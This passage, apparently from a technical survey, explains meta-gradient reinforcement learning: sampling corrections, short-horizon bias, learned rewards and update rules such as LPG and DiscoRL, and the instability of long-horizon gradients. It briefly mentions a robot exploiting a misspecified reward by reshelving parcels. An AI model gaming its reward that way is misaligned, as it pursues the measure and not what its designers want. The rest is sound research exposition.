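The error is small here because η rewards the same action that the outcome measure counts. In a variant of this example, the bandit is behind a door, the learned reward for arm 1 is fixed at 1, and η is a bonus for opening the door. The agent has one weight for the door and another for the arms, both starting at zero. In the first round, it only decides whether to open the door. In the second round, it decides again and gets one pull if it opens the door. The final test puts the agent in front of the arms and measures its chance of picking arm 1.

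With the recorded actions fixed, η changes only the door weight, which the test does not use, so the direct part of the derivative is exactly zero. But a larger bonus makes the agent open the door more often in the second round, and the agent can learn about the arms only behind the door. At η = 1, the chance of an open door rises by 0.5 × 0.118 = 0.059 per unit of η, and an open door adds 0.5 × 0.122 = 0.061 to the average test result. The true derivative is the product of these, about 0.0036, and all of it comes from the sampling correction. If the outcome measure also subtracted a tiny penalty for a habit of opening doors, plain differentiation would give a negative number, and the outer loop would remove a useful bonus.

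Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this matters in practice. They added the correction to MAML, called the result E-MAML, and built a grid game, Krazy World, where the agent must learn in each new world which tiles give reward, block it or kill it. E-MAML learned faster than MAML, but MAML eventually reached a comparable score. The researchers had expected the extra term to encourage exploration, but they write that this interpretation "remains an open question". *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original MAML does not learn a good exploration strategy, and that E-MAML does better but has trouble crediting individual actions. This happens because the formula multiplies the score of every action in the early data by the same later return.

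### What the correction costs

The correction removes bias but adds noise. Vuorio and colleagues measured both effects on a bandit with 30 arms, most of which gave almost no reward. The agent made 29 REINFORCE updates of ten pulls each, and the outer loop tuned two learning rates, one for the first eight updates and one for the rest. The gradient for these learning rates has the same two parts as the gradient for a reward function. For comparison, they also estimated the gradient by finite differences, rerunning training with slightly different learning rates and comparing the results.

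From nine starting points, the corrected estimator reached the same optimum as finite differences, while plain differentiation drove the learning rates away from it. In a similar bandit with a longer training run, the unbiased estimator, which differentiates through all 79 updates and includes the full correction, had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than that of an uncorrected estimator that differentiates through only one update. Part of this difference arises because the one-update estimator's gradients were about ten times too small, and rescaling them would multiply their variance by about a hundred.

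Larger batches make the correction noisier, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they average out the noise. Every trajectory in the batch influences the update, so the correction's estimator adds up all their scores and multiplies the sum by the same final return. One remedy is to multiply the correction by a weight between 0 and 1.

With truncation, the correction can increase the bias, because the program differentiates through only a window of updates and the factors dθ(t)/dη inside the correction are therefore wrong. Vuorio and colleagues saw this increase at some settings of the learning rates but not at others. Even so, corrected estimators with truncation tended to end at better learning rates.

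The next experiment used a small reinforcement learning problem, a room of 25 squares with two objects, one good and one bad, which swapped values every 6,400 steps. The outer loop trained a network that controlled how random the policy stayed. The length of the window affected the result most. The correction seemed to help with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones.

In these problems, lengthening the window reduced bias with less added noise than strengthening the correction did. This suggests lengthening the window first if memory allows, trying the correction when the window has to be short, and accepting the bias when the corrected gradient is too noisy to learn from. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few simple problems, with three random seeds in the room experiment. The advice also fails for a reward like the door bonus, where the uncorrected gradient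 contains no signal. A black-box method, which perturbs the parameters and compares the results of whole training runs, needs no separate correction. *ES-MAML* (2019) used one to learn to search four corners for a reward, without the changes that the policy-gradient version of MAML needed. But in the room experiment, a black-box method learned quickly and then drifted away from what it had found. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that every estimator they tried had severe drawbacks.

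### Second derivatives and the outer value function

Much of the earlier research on these estimators was about the second derivative that the backward pass needs. The DiCE method and its successors estimate the second derivative of the average return. In 2021, Tang, Kozuno and colleagues showed in *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* that many of these estimates have a common form. Off-policy evaluation, often done by importance sampling, uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would do. When the two policies are the same, every probability ratio equals 1 but its derivative is not zero, so differentiating the estimate keeps the effect of the policy on its own data.

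A long trajectory requires multiplying many such ratios, which makes the estimate noisy. Tang and colleagues limit the product to K ratios. With K = 1, the first derivative is exact on average but the second is biased. With K = 2, both are exact on average, but the variance is higher.

Vuorio and colleagues object to the target itself. A real agent takes a step computed from the particular data it collected, rather than following the gradient of the average return. The right derivative is therefore the derivative of that sampled step, which ordinary backpropagation provides. Using the second derivative of the average return adds an incorrect term, and in the 30-armed bandit DiCE also moved the learning rates away from the optimum. The objection is sound for small batches. With an extremely large batch, the sampled step would nearly equal the average step, and the target of Tang and colleagues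 would be correct. They also acknowledge that the two estimates they multiply can be correlated in a finite sample, which causes the same kind of bias as LIRPG's reuse of a single button press.

Bias can also enter through the critic, the network that predicts future reward in order to reduce noise. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, 2022) studies agents that tune their own discount factor. The critic is trained with the agent's current discount, but the outcome measure uses a fixed and usually higher one. Using the same critic for both undervalues the distant future, so the outer loop favors short-sighted policies. In a toy chain built to reward patience, agents that started with a discount of 0.95 failed to raise it and settled on a short-sighted policy. Agents solved the task when the researchers added a value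 function for the outer discount. In the game Snake, both versions eventually reached the maximum return, but the corrected one got there faster. The researchers chose low starting discounts to bring the problem out, so the toy result doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

A learned reward creates the same mismatch, because a critic trained on that reward does not predict the outcome measure. A separate outer critic fixes this, but a baseline can still bias the sampling correction. Vuorio and colleagues showed that this can happen with any baseline trained on the inner data, because the baseline then depends on the same samples.

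### Steps with no useful derivative

Besides choosing actions, a training run includes other steps whose results either stay the same or change abruptly when the reward changes slightly. The two standard ways to handle such a step are a relaxation, which replaces it with a smooth approximation and differentiates that, and a score-function estimator, which keeps the step and differentiates the probability of the random choices that led to it.

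| Step | Relaxation | Score-function estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | Works with a differentiable scorer, with some bias | Works, with more noise |
| Clipping | Only by changing the update | No, since clipping involves no chance |
| Pass-or-fail check | Only with a learned substitute for the check | Works if some attempts pass |
| Human judgment | Only with a learned model of the rater | Works, with fresh ratings |
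| Stopping rule | Possible in principle | Only if the rule is random |
| Checkpoint selection | Possible in principle | Only if the selection is random |

**Sampled tokens.** A language model writes by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. A relaxation instead feeds a weighted mixture of tokens into the next step, so that the derivative can pass through. In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The best version used real tokens to generate text and the mixture only to differentiate. It scored 0.763 on held-out reviews, against 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO, and its gradient variance was 0.003, against 0.050 for REINFORCE. But the version that used mixtures throughout had a variance of 68.44, more than a thousand times that of REINFORCE, although Nel argues that a relaxation never has the higher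 variance. The advantage evidently depends on how the relaxation is used, and these results come from a single task. The method also needs a differentiable reward model with the same vocabulary as the language model.

The score-function estimator has no such requirement, but programmers can still lose the effect of sampling by accident. Language-model training often includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, measured by the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities on text sampled from the trained model. If a programmer puts this log ratio into the loss and differentiates it, the average gradient is zero, so the penalty adds only noise. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes this kind of error in several open-source releases. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics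 problems with four strengths of penalty. With the log ratio in the loss, training became unstable at two strengths for one model and at three for the other. Moving the log ratio into the reward, where the score-function estimator handles it, gave a correct gradient and stable training. Another common version of the penalty also trained stably, even though its gradient is biased.

The estimator also needs the correct probability of each sampled token. Large systems often use one program to generate text and another to train, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reweighting each token does not fully correct this because it leaves the distribution of the preceding text unchanged. LIRPG's importance sampling has the same limitation.

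PPO limits its updates by clipping its objective once the ratio of an action's new to old probability leaves a narrow range. Beyond that range, the action contributes nothing to the update, so a small change in its reward has no effect. The recorded derivative of zero is correct, but it doesn't reflect the possibility that a larger change in the reward would reverse the direction of the update and make the action contribute again. A smooth cutoff would restore some signal, but the derivative would describe real training only if the agent trained with the smooth cutoff too.

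**Pass-or-fail checks.** A unit test returns 1 or 0 and cannot run on a mixture of tokens, but the score-function estimator needs only the result. *ARCA* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training uses REINFORCE with a baseline computed from the group. Sampling makes this work because the probability of passing changes smoothly with the weights, even though a single result jumps between 0 and 1. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several training methods amount to gradient ascent on some function of that probability. For instance, training only on the correct answers roughly maximizes its logarithm, which gives extra weight to questions that the model rarely gets right. If no attempt passes, there is no signal, and even a pass does not identify which tokens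 contributed to it, as Bista points out.

**Human judgments.** The score-function estimator can also use human ratings, because it needs only a number for each sampled output, not a formula for the rater. But the outer loop changes the policy at every step, and each new policy produces outputs that nobody has rated. Developers therefore usually train a reward model to predict the ratings. A program can differentiate that model, as Nel did, but the gradient then reflects the model's errors too.

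**Stopping rules.** Suppose training stops when a validation score falls below its previous value. A small change in η usually leaves the stopping point where it was, and automatic differentiation returns the derivative for that fixed number of updates. Occasionally the change moves the stopping point, and the outcome jumps. These jumps can contribute to the derivative of the outcome averaged over many random runs, but automatic differentiation omits them.

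The closest evidence on how to differentiate through discrete steps comes from simulations of epidemics and economies. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) replaces a hard condition with a smooth weight on both branches when computing the derivative. A steep weight gives a signal only very close to the threshold, while a shallow one gives a weak signal. Using this on a stopping rule would mean continuing training past the point where the rule stopped it, so that both branches had a result to compare. Arya and colleagues offer an unbiased alternative that tracks the jumps instead of smoothing them. Suppose a coin lands on 1 with probability p = 0.6 and on 0 otherwise. When it lands on 0, their method records that it could have landed on 1 and gives that alternative a weight of 2.5. This happens 40 percent of the time, so the average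 is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, the correct derivative of the coin's expected value with respect to p. The method requires computing what would have followed from the alternative, which is possible in a simulator but not on a physical robot. They demonstrated it on random walks and other simulations much smaller than a modern training run.

**Checkpoint selection.** Developers often save several checkpoints of a model during training and keep the one with the best validation score. If that score is also the outcome measure, the derivative of the selected checkpoint's score is correct except at exact ties, as it was for Sorg and colleagues' planner. If the two scores differ, the outcome can jump when a different checkpoint is selected, and the derivative misses that jump. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues' relaxation for choices of this kind would average the checkpoints' outcomes, giving more weight to those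 with higher validation scores. A designer could instead pick a checkpoint at random, using those weights as probabilities. The score-function estimator would then apply, but the designer would sometimes have to keep a worse model.

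## Learning rewards and update rules across many training runs

LIRPG tunes its reward for one agent's next update. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues wanted a reward that could train new agents from scratch, so they simulated many complete training runs and carried only the reward over from one run to the next.

### One reward, many lifetimes

A lifetime is one complete training run. Each lifetime starts with a new random policy and a task drawn from a family of related tasks. The agent trains for a fixed number of episodes, keeping its policy from one episode to the next, and the program discards the policy at the end. The agent learns from the intrinsic reward alone. The outcome measure is the lifetime return, the discounted total of the task reward over every episode, including the early ones when the agent is still incompetent.

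The reward network is recurrent and reads the whole history of the lifetime, including the task rewards and the points where episodes ended. It can therefore reward a visit to a new place once and stop rewarding it later. With G(t) for the lifetime return from step t onward, the meta-gradient is

dJ/dη = E[Σ G(t) × ∇log π(a(t)|s(t); θ(t)) × dθ(t)/dη]

The product of G(t) and ∇log π is an ordinary policy gradient, except that G(t) counts rewards over the rest of the lifetime instead of the rest of the episode. Multiplying by dθ(t)/dη gives the gradient with respect to the reward parameters. Because G(t) extends past the end of the episode, an action gets credit for whatever the agent later learns from its result. The formula therefore includes the sampling correction, and a bonus for opening a door would get the credit that plain differentiation leaves out.

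An exact calculation would differentiate through the whole lifetime, which can contain thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues differentiated through only five, which in their largest environment cover 80 time steps of a lifetime that can last 500,000. This truncation leaves out the return that arrives after those five updates and the reward's effect on the policy more than five updates later.

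A lifetime value function stands in for the missing return. This second recurrent network, written U here, reads the same history as the reward network and predicts how much task reward the agent will collect in the rest of its lifetime. The program adds up the n rewards that remain in the window and finishes the sum with the prediction:

G(t) ≈ r(t+1) + γr(t+2) + … + γ^(n−1) r(t+n) + γ^n U(history up to step t+n)

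Nothing compensates for the missing effect on the policy. The intrinsic reward gets credit for all the predicted consequences of changing the agent's behavior within five updates, but no credit for building up a skill that shows only after fifty.

### What the learned rewards encouraged

The experiments used four small grid worlds, each designed to make one kind of knowledge useful.

| Environment | Task | Episodes per lifetime | What the learned reward encouraged |
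|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Find an invisible goal in one of four rooms | 200 | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then going back to it |
| Random ABC | Choose among three objects whose values differ between lifetimes | 50 | Trying A and C, then repeating the better one, and always avoiding B |
| Key-Box | Fetch a key, then open one of three boxes | 5,000 | Fetching the key before going to a box |
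| Non-stationary ABC | Choose among three objects, two of which swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 | Committing less firmly to the best object shortly before a swap |

In Empty Rooms, agents with the learned reward learned faster than agents that used the task reward, with or without a count-based bonus. The count-based bonus kept encouraging exploration after agents had found the goal, but the learned reward stopped doing so because every lifetime in its training had exactly one goal. In Key-Box, which has more than 3 billion distinct states, agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration.

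The oddest result was in Non-stationary ABC, where the reward network began to penalize the agent for going to the best object a few episodes before the values swapped. This made the policy more random, so the agent adapted sooner after the swap. A designer writing a reward by hand would be unlikely to think of this.

The learned rewards had a large head start in these comparisons. The program ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward network 200,000 times, which amounts to at least half a million lifetimes for Random ABC. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the baselines carried nothing over between lifetimes. The experiments therefore show that a reward can store knowledge about a family of tasks, but not that learning a reward is an efficient way to solve one task.

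### Short-horizon bias

The object values in Random ABC show why the outcome measure has to cover the whole lifetime. Object A's value is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and C's from 0 to 0.5, so on average A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25. An agent with only one episode should therefore go to C. An agent with 50 episodes does better to try A and C once each and then stick with the better of the two, which is worth 0.396 on average. Compared with always going to C, this earns an average of 0.25 less in the episode spent trying A, but 0.146 more in every episode from the third onward.

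An outer loop that counts only the current episode always favors C over an untried A, because C is never worth less than 0. It would therefore learn a reward that never encourages an agent to try A, even with correct derivatives. Over 50 episodes, always going to C yields 12.5 on average, while trying both and keeping the better one yields 19.25.

Truncated meta-gradients tend to favor quick gains, a tendency called short-horizon bias. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named it in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, a study of learning rates. They analyzed a loss that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, with noisy gradients. A low learning rate immediately reduces the fluctuations caused by noise in the steep directions, but it also slows progress along the flat ones, where most of the long-run improvement is.

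Two directions are enough to show the reversal. Suppose the steep direction has curvature 1, gradient noise with variance 1, and an initial loss of 0.5. The flat direction has curvature 0.01, no noise, and an initial loss of 2. After one update, the expected loss is 2.41 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 2.46 with a learning rate of 1, so the lower rate looks better. After 100 updates, the expected loss is 1.66 with the lower rate and 0.77 with the higher one.

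When Wu and colleagues tuned learning rates for real neural networks, the outer loop produced values that were too small by several orders of magnitude, even with a horizon of 100 updates. This bias requires both noise and uneven curvature, and training a large network involves both. Without noise, or with the same curvature and noise in every direction, the greedy choice of learning rate was also the best one in the long run.

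A lifetime value function reduces the bias to the extent that its predictions are accurate. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the lifetime return with the return of the current episode, the learned rewards got worse in Random ABC, Non-stationary ABC and Key-Box, where an agent sometimes has to accept a low return in one episode to gain information. Removing the history from the reward network's input also hurt performance, because the network could no longer stop rewarding the agent for trying object A once it had already done so.

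### New bodies and new learners

Zheng and colleagues argue that a reward stores what an agent should do, while a policy stores how to do it. If so, a learned reward should still work when the "how" changes. They tested this in Random ABC by training new agents with a reward network that had already been trained. Some agents had their left and right actions swapped, and their up and down actions swapped. Others had four extra actions for moving diagonally. A third group learned by Q-learning, although the reward network had been trained only with actor-critic agents. The reward was useful to all of them. It depends on the situations an agent reaches and not on the actions it takes, so swapping the controls doesn't change it.

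The comparison included MAML and RL², two methods that carry over a policy. RL² uses a recurrent policy network that retains information from earlier episodes of the lifetime. With the original controls, RL² did better than the learned reward, and both methods performed well from the first episode because their policies could already move around the grid. Agents with the learned reward had to learn this from scratch, but by the end they did better than MAML and about as well as RL². With the controls swapped, both policy methods did badly. Neither can be applied to an agent with extra actions or a different learning algorithm.

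The tests changed only the agent's controls and learning method, which is less than the phrase "changes in the dynamics" in the paper's abstract suggests. The room, the objects and the ranges of their values stayed the same. A reward network that has learned to penalize object B would presumably still penalize it in a world where B was the best object.

### From a learned reward to a learned objective

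A typical agent turns rewards into a target, an estimate of how good the result of an action was, and uses it to adjust its policy and value predictions. Researchers normally write the formula for the target by hand. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) replaced the formula with a neural network. Their algorithm, FRODO, feeds a stretch of experience, including the rewards and the agent's value predictions, through the network in reverse order, and the network outputs the target. After the agent makes five updates this way, the program scores it on new experience with a standard hand-written objective and differentiates back through all five updates to train the network.

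FRODO learns the objective while a single agent trains on a single task, so it doesn't need many training runs. But if the objective goes wrong and ruins the agent, FRODO can't start over with a new one. Xu and colleagues expected a network that outputs a target to be safer than one that outputs a loss, because an update toward a target at least moves toward a specific value. On eight Atari games, the version that learned a loss did poorly throughout.

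In a test on a toy game called Catch, FRODO discovered bootstrapping, a known technique in which the agent uses its own prediction of later reward in place of reward it has not yet seen. In Catch, a pellet falls down a grid 11 rows high, and the agent moves a paddle to catch it. The inner updates used only three steps at a time, too few to connect an early move with the catch without bootstrapping, but FRODO still learned to play perfectly.

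FRODO was based on IMPALA, a hand-designed actor-critic algorithm. Over 16 billion frames of training on each of 57 Atari games, FRODO improved more slowly than IMPALA at first but eventually overtook it in median score. This result depended on a hand-written penalty that Xu and colleagues added to pull each target toward the next reward plus the discounted next target, the relation that standard targets obey. Performance dropped considerably without the penalty and also suffered when the penalty was ten times as strong.

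### An update rule that trains other agents

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) removed more of the hand-written structure. Its Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) trains agents that output a policy and a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. A recurrent network reads the rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and the 30 numbers. For each step, it outputs how much more or less likely to make the action and what the 30 numbers should have been. The outer loop therefore learns both what the agent should predict and how to use the predictions. The network never reads the observations or the identity of the actions, so the same rule can train an agent in any environment.

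The rule was trained on 15 toy environments, mostly small grids and chains in which the first action determines a reward at the end. According to Oh, Hessel and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* (2020), 960 lifetimes ran in parallel for about 10 billion steps in total, and the meta-gradient passed through five updates at a time. A lifetime contained roughly 800 to 23,000 updates, depending on the environment.

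The 30 numbers came to encode expected future reward. A small network could recover the true values of states from them at several discount factors at once. LPG beat A2C on most of the toy environments, even though the outer loop used A2C to compute the meta-gradient. The researchers then used the finished rule to train agents on Atari games, which are very different from the toy environments. The agents beat human scores on 14 of 57 games, but A2C was still better overall.

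Training the rule was fragile because a random update rule tends to ruin the agents it trains, and the meta-gradients then explode. Oh and colleagues restarted any lifetime whose policy had become deterministic, penalized extreme outputs, and used a separate search procedure to choose each environment's learning rate. Without the penalties or the search, training tended to become very unstable. A simpler version that kept ordinary value predictions trained stably but learned a worse rule.

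### DiscoRL

Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind scaled up the idea in *Nature*, using full-sized games instead of toy ones. Their discovered rule, DiscoRL, is again a network that outputs targets for an agent's policy and for predictions without a fixed meaning. They trained one version, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on those games plus the ProcGen and DMLab-30 collections.

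The gradient still passes through a window of updates, not a whole lifetime, which lasted between 20 and 200 million steps. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, computed such gradients more efficiently by changing the order of the calculation. Standard software multiplies a vector by the matrix of second derivatives by applying reverse mode to another reverse-mode calculation, and must store the intermediate results of both. Because the matrix is symmetric, forward mode can compute the same product without storing the inner backward pass. In common setups, this reduced memory use more than tenfold and running time by up to a quarter, and the gradients for the window were still exact.

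The reading notes *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) collect the main figures. Training Disco103 took 206 agents and 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. Disco57 reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores, where human play is 1) of 13.86 on Atari, higher than any published hand-designed rule. Disco57 had learned from those same games, so its results on other benchmarks are better evidence of how general the rule is. It beat the published methods in the comparison on ProcGen, which it had never seen. On NetHack, a hard dungeon game, it came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without game-specific rewards. Disco103 matched Disco57 on Atari and did better on every other benchmark, reaching human level on Crafter, a survival game that neither rule had trained on.

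That pattern suggests that varied training environments matter more than anything designed into the update rule. It does not show that meta-gradients are the best way to find such a rule. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain of a "severe lack of comparison" between the available methods.

### Tests and successors in 2026

DeepMind released Disco103, so other researchers could test it and build on it. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) asked whether the training games need human designers. GREMLIN repeats DiscoRL's procedure on 16 games made of random neural networks, in which one network determines how the world changes and others determine the reward. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 evaluation games, including six that people had designed. It mostly did worse than DQN, a standard hand-designed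 form of Q-learning. On LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the average return was 47 with GREMLIN, 94 with Disco103 and 188 with DQN.

DQN also beat Disco103 on four of the six human-designed games. The tests used small networks, compact descriptions of the game instead of images, and 4 million steps per agent, whereas DeepMind's Atari agents learned from images for 200 million. Disco103's advantage may therefore depend on conditions like those it was discovered under. GREMLIN came from a single discovery run with less than a hundredth of the experience used to discover Disco57, so its scores are weak evidence of what discovery on random games could achieve.

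In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 with a partner that was also learning, a situation absent from its training. In a navigation task, it performed worse than MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, after about 131,000 steps, but better when training ran eight times as long. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with MAPPO, which had learned habits that worked only with their usual teammates.

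In Luo and Li's shorter navigation runs, the team's return rose by 1.07 during training with Disco103. But when they paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. An outer loop that maximized team return as its outcome measure would have counted the training as a success for the agent's update rule.

### What each kind of learning does to the goal

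Discovered update rules make agents learn faster or reach higher scores, but they take the reward as given, so they don't reduce the risk that it is misspecified. If the warehouse robot still earns a reward for every parcel it shelves, a better update rule will only help it discover the reshelving trick sooner.

A learned reward can remove the trick if the outcome measure is right, but it can also introduce a wrong goal. In Random ABC, the penalty for going to B was correct in every lifetime used in the outer loop, and an agent trained only on that reward has no other source of information about what the designer wants. If B became the best object, the agent would learn to avoid it, and the reward network would probably never receive evidence that its penalty was wrong.

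Learned rewards and learned update rules overlap in practice. The reward network in Random ABC responds to the task reward, so it acts partly as an update rule. A learned update rule could also act partly as a reward. Nothing in LPG's design forces the network to make rewarded actions more likely, and Oh and colleagues warn that a discovered algorithm could pick up unintended biases from its training environments. A designer can check how far a learned component determines the agent's goal by freezing it, changing the task reward, and seeing whether new agents follow the change. Disco103 has trained agents on many games with very different rewards, which is good evidence that its agents follow the task reward. The lifetime rewards have been tested this way only with values inside their training ranges.

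## Differentiating a complete training run

Zheng and colleagues' lifetime rewards and Oh and colleagues' Learned Policy Gradient were both learned by differentiating through five updates at a time. Differentiating through the complete run would account for every update's effect on the final result, which would remove short-horizon bias. But Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) argued in *Gradients are Not All You Need* that derivatives through long computations are often useless even when they are exact. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues computed such derivatives for models with up to 2 billion parameters and used them to choose training data. Their work is the best available response to the objection, but it answers only part of it.

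### A product of a thousand factors

The backward pass multiplies the slope by ∂h/∂s once per update, and this factor causes the trouble. For a policy with a single weight, trained by gradient ascent on an objective J with step size α, the factor is 1 + αJ″, where J″ is J's curvature. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so with a small step size the factor is below 1, and training pulls nearby starting points together. In a valley between two peaks the curvature is positive and the factor is above 1. Two runs on either side of the valley floor climb different peaks, however close together they start.

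With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 1 or −1, the factors are 1.01 and 0.99, which look harmless. Over 1,000 updates they give

1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000 and 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

After 10,000 updates, the first product passes 10⁴³, which is too large for an ordinary 32-bit number.

With many weights, the factor is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its eigenvalues are the amounts by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions, and some can easily be above 1 while others are below. Suppose every update multiplies the slope by 1.01 in one direction and by 0.99 in another. After 1,000 updates, a slope that started out equally large in both directions is about 500 million times larger in the first. Scaling the gradient down doesn't help, because the information about the second direction is practically gone.

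When the stretching directions dominate, the system can become chaotic, meaning that tiny changes at the start lead to very different results. The derivative is still correct for an infinitesimal change, but the outer loop takes steps of finite size. If the outcome measure rises and falls many times within one step, the slope at the starting point does not predict the measure's value at the end of the step.

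### A learned optimizer and a simulated robot

Metz and colleagues looked for this problem in a learned optimizer, a neural network that computes weight updates in place of a hand-written rule. They used it to train a small network to recognize handwritten digits, always on the same batch of data to remove randomness. Then they shifted the optimizer's weights along a line and plotted the average log loss over the training run. The curve was smooth for short runs but had jagged stretches for longer ones. They also perturbed the optimizer's weights slightly and measured how much the meta-gradient varied. The variance grew modestly with the length of the run at some points on the line and exponentially at others.

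This line was chosen from ten candidates to bring out the instability, and many random directions were flat and well behaved. The experiment shows that exact meta-gradients can explode in ordinary training, but not how often they do.

The robot experiment used Ant, a four-legged body in the differentiable physics simulator Brax. The researchers differentiated the reward with respect to the policy's weights through 400 steps of simulation. An extensive search over settings found no useful policy. When they cut the backward pass into short pieces, Ant learned to lunge slightly to the right and stay on its feet. It learned to walk only when the pieces were within a narrow range of intermediate lengths. Clipping the gradients to a maximum size never gave a positive result. PPO, which doesn't use the simulator's derivatives, easily outperformed every version.

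Stability also depended on the policy's initial weights. Multiplying them by 0.01 brought most eigenvalues close to 1, and the gradients stopped exploding.

The chaos in the Ant result comes from the physics rather than from training. Computing a meta-gradient for a reward usually doesn't require differentiating through the physics, because the score-function estimator doesn't use derivatives of the environment's dynamics. It still requires multiplying the Jacobians of the policy updates, so the learned optimizer is a closer comparison than Ant.

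### Why a method without derivatives can be less noisy

One remedy is smoothing, which replaces the outcome at η with its average over small random perturbations:

V_σ(η) = E[V(η + σε)]

Here ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the perturbation. Averaging removes ripples much narrower than σ and keeps the broad shape. For a single parameter, there are two ways to estimate the slope of the smoothed outcome from one perturbed run:

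- With the derivative: V′(η + σε)
- With the score alone: V(η + σε) × ε/σ

The second is the score-function estimator, applied to the perturbation instead of to an agent's action. It has the same average as the first, but its variance depends on how large V is rather than how steep V is. If V is a success rate between 0 and 1, this variance stays bounded however long training lasts, whereas the variance of the first can grow exponentially.

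Metz and colleagues illustrate this with a shallow bowl covered in ripples, 0.1 sin(kx) + (x/10)² + 0.1, smoothed with σ = 0.3. A larger k makes the ripples narrower and steeper without making them taller. At the bottom of the bowl, x = 0, the variances are:

| Ripple frequency k | Variance with the derivative | Variance with the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00007 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
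| 100 | 50 | 0.17 |

So the derivative works far better than the score-only method on a gentle surface, but far worse on a rough one. The score-only method also needs more runs as the number of parameters grows, which this example doesn't show because x is a single number. Each run tests only one random direction, so with a million reward parameters an accurate estimate takes an enormous number of runs.

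Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *PIPPS*, had already seen the difference in simulated control tasks. They trained a controller inside a learned model of the physical system and found that the direction of the backpropagated gradient became essentially random. Even millions of simulated trajectories would not have averaged out the noise, whereas score-function estimates were accurate with a few hundred. They then combined the two estimates at every step of the backward pass, giving more weight to the one with lower variance. This sometimes improved on backpropagation alone by a factor of a million.

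Research on learned optimizers has largely moved to methods that use only scores. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) uses persistent evolution strategies, which apply a new perturbation to the optimizer's weights in every segment of 50 updates. The program multiplies each segment's loss by the sum of all the perturbations the run has received so far. An early perturbation therefore gets credit for effects that appear many segments later, and splitting the run introduces no truncation bias.

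Huang and colleagues trained their optimizers on tiny image-recognition tasks in less than seven hours on one GPU. The best optimizer trained a 124-million-parameter language model to a lower loss than AdamW or Muon, two leading hand-designed optimizers, although Muon did better with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. An outer loop can evidently learn from long runs without backpropagation, at least when it adjusts only a small network.

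### REPLAY

A reward network or a set of training data can have far too many adjustable numbers for this approach, which is the main reason to compute the exact derivative. Engstrom and colleagues solved the memory problem of reverse mode with REPLAY, an algorithm that stores a few training states and reruns parts of training to recreate the others.

For a run of 4,096 updates and a branching number k of 8, REPLAY trains the model once and saves eight states, 512 updates apart. It then goes back to the start of the last 512 updates, retrains from there, and saves eight states, 64 updates apart. It does the same within the last 64 updates and then within the last eight, where it saves every state. Once the backward pass has crossed those eight updates, REPLAY deletes their states, rebuilds the eight before them, and continues this way to the beginning of the run.

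There are four levels, because 8⁴ = 4,096, and each holds at most eight states. REPLAY therefore stores about 32 states instead of 4,096. Each level requires rerunning the equivalent of one complete training run, so the program performs five times the usual number of training steps, including the original run. In general, T updates require about k × log_k(T) stored states and 1 + log_k(T) times the training steps. With k = 64 instead of 8, the same run would need about 128 states but only three times the steps.

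For a model with a billion weights, one state takes about 12 gigabytes if the optimizer keeps two running averages per weight. Storing all 4,096 states would take about 49 terabytes, while 32 states take under 400 gigabytes.

Counting training steps understates the compute required. Each update includes a backward pass, and differentiating the update takes two to three times as many operations as that pass. The implementation also needed 32-bit arithmetic and couldn't use the specialized software that makes ordinary training fast. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes REPLAY's compute as comparable to that of training, although it is at least five times as much.

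REPLAY works only if training is deterministic. If the data arrived in a different order during retraining, the weights would differ, and the backward pass would multiply factors from different runs. The derivative is exact, but only for one fixed sequence of random choices.

### Making training smooth enough

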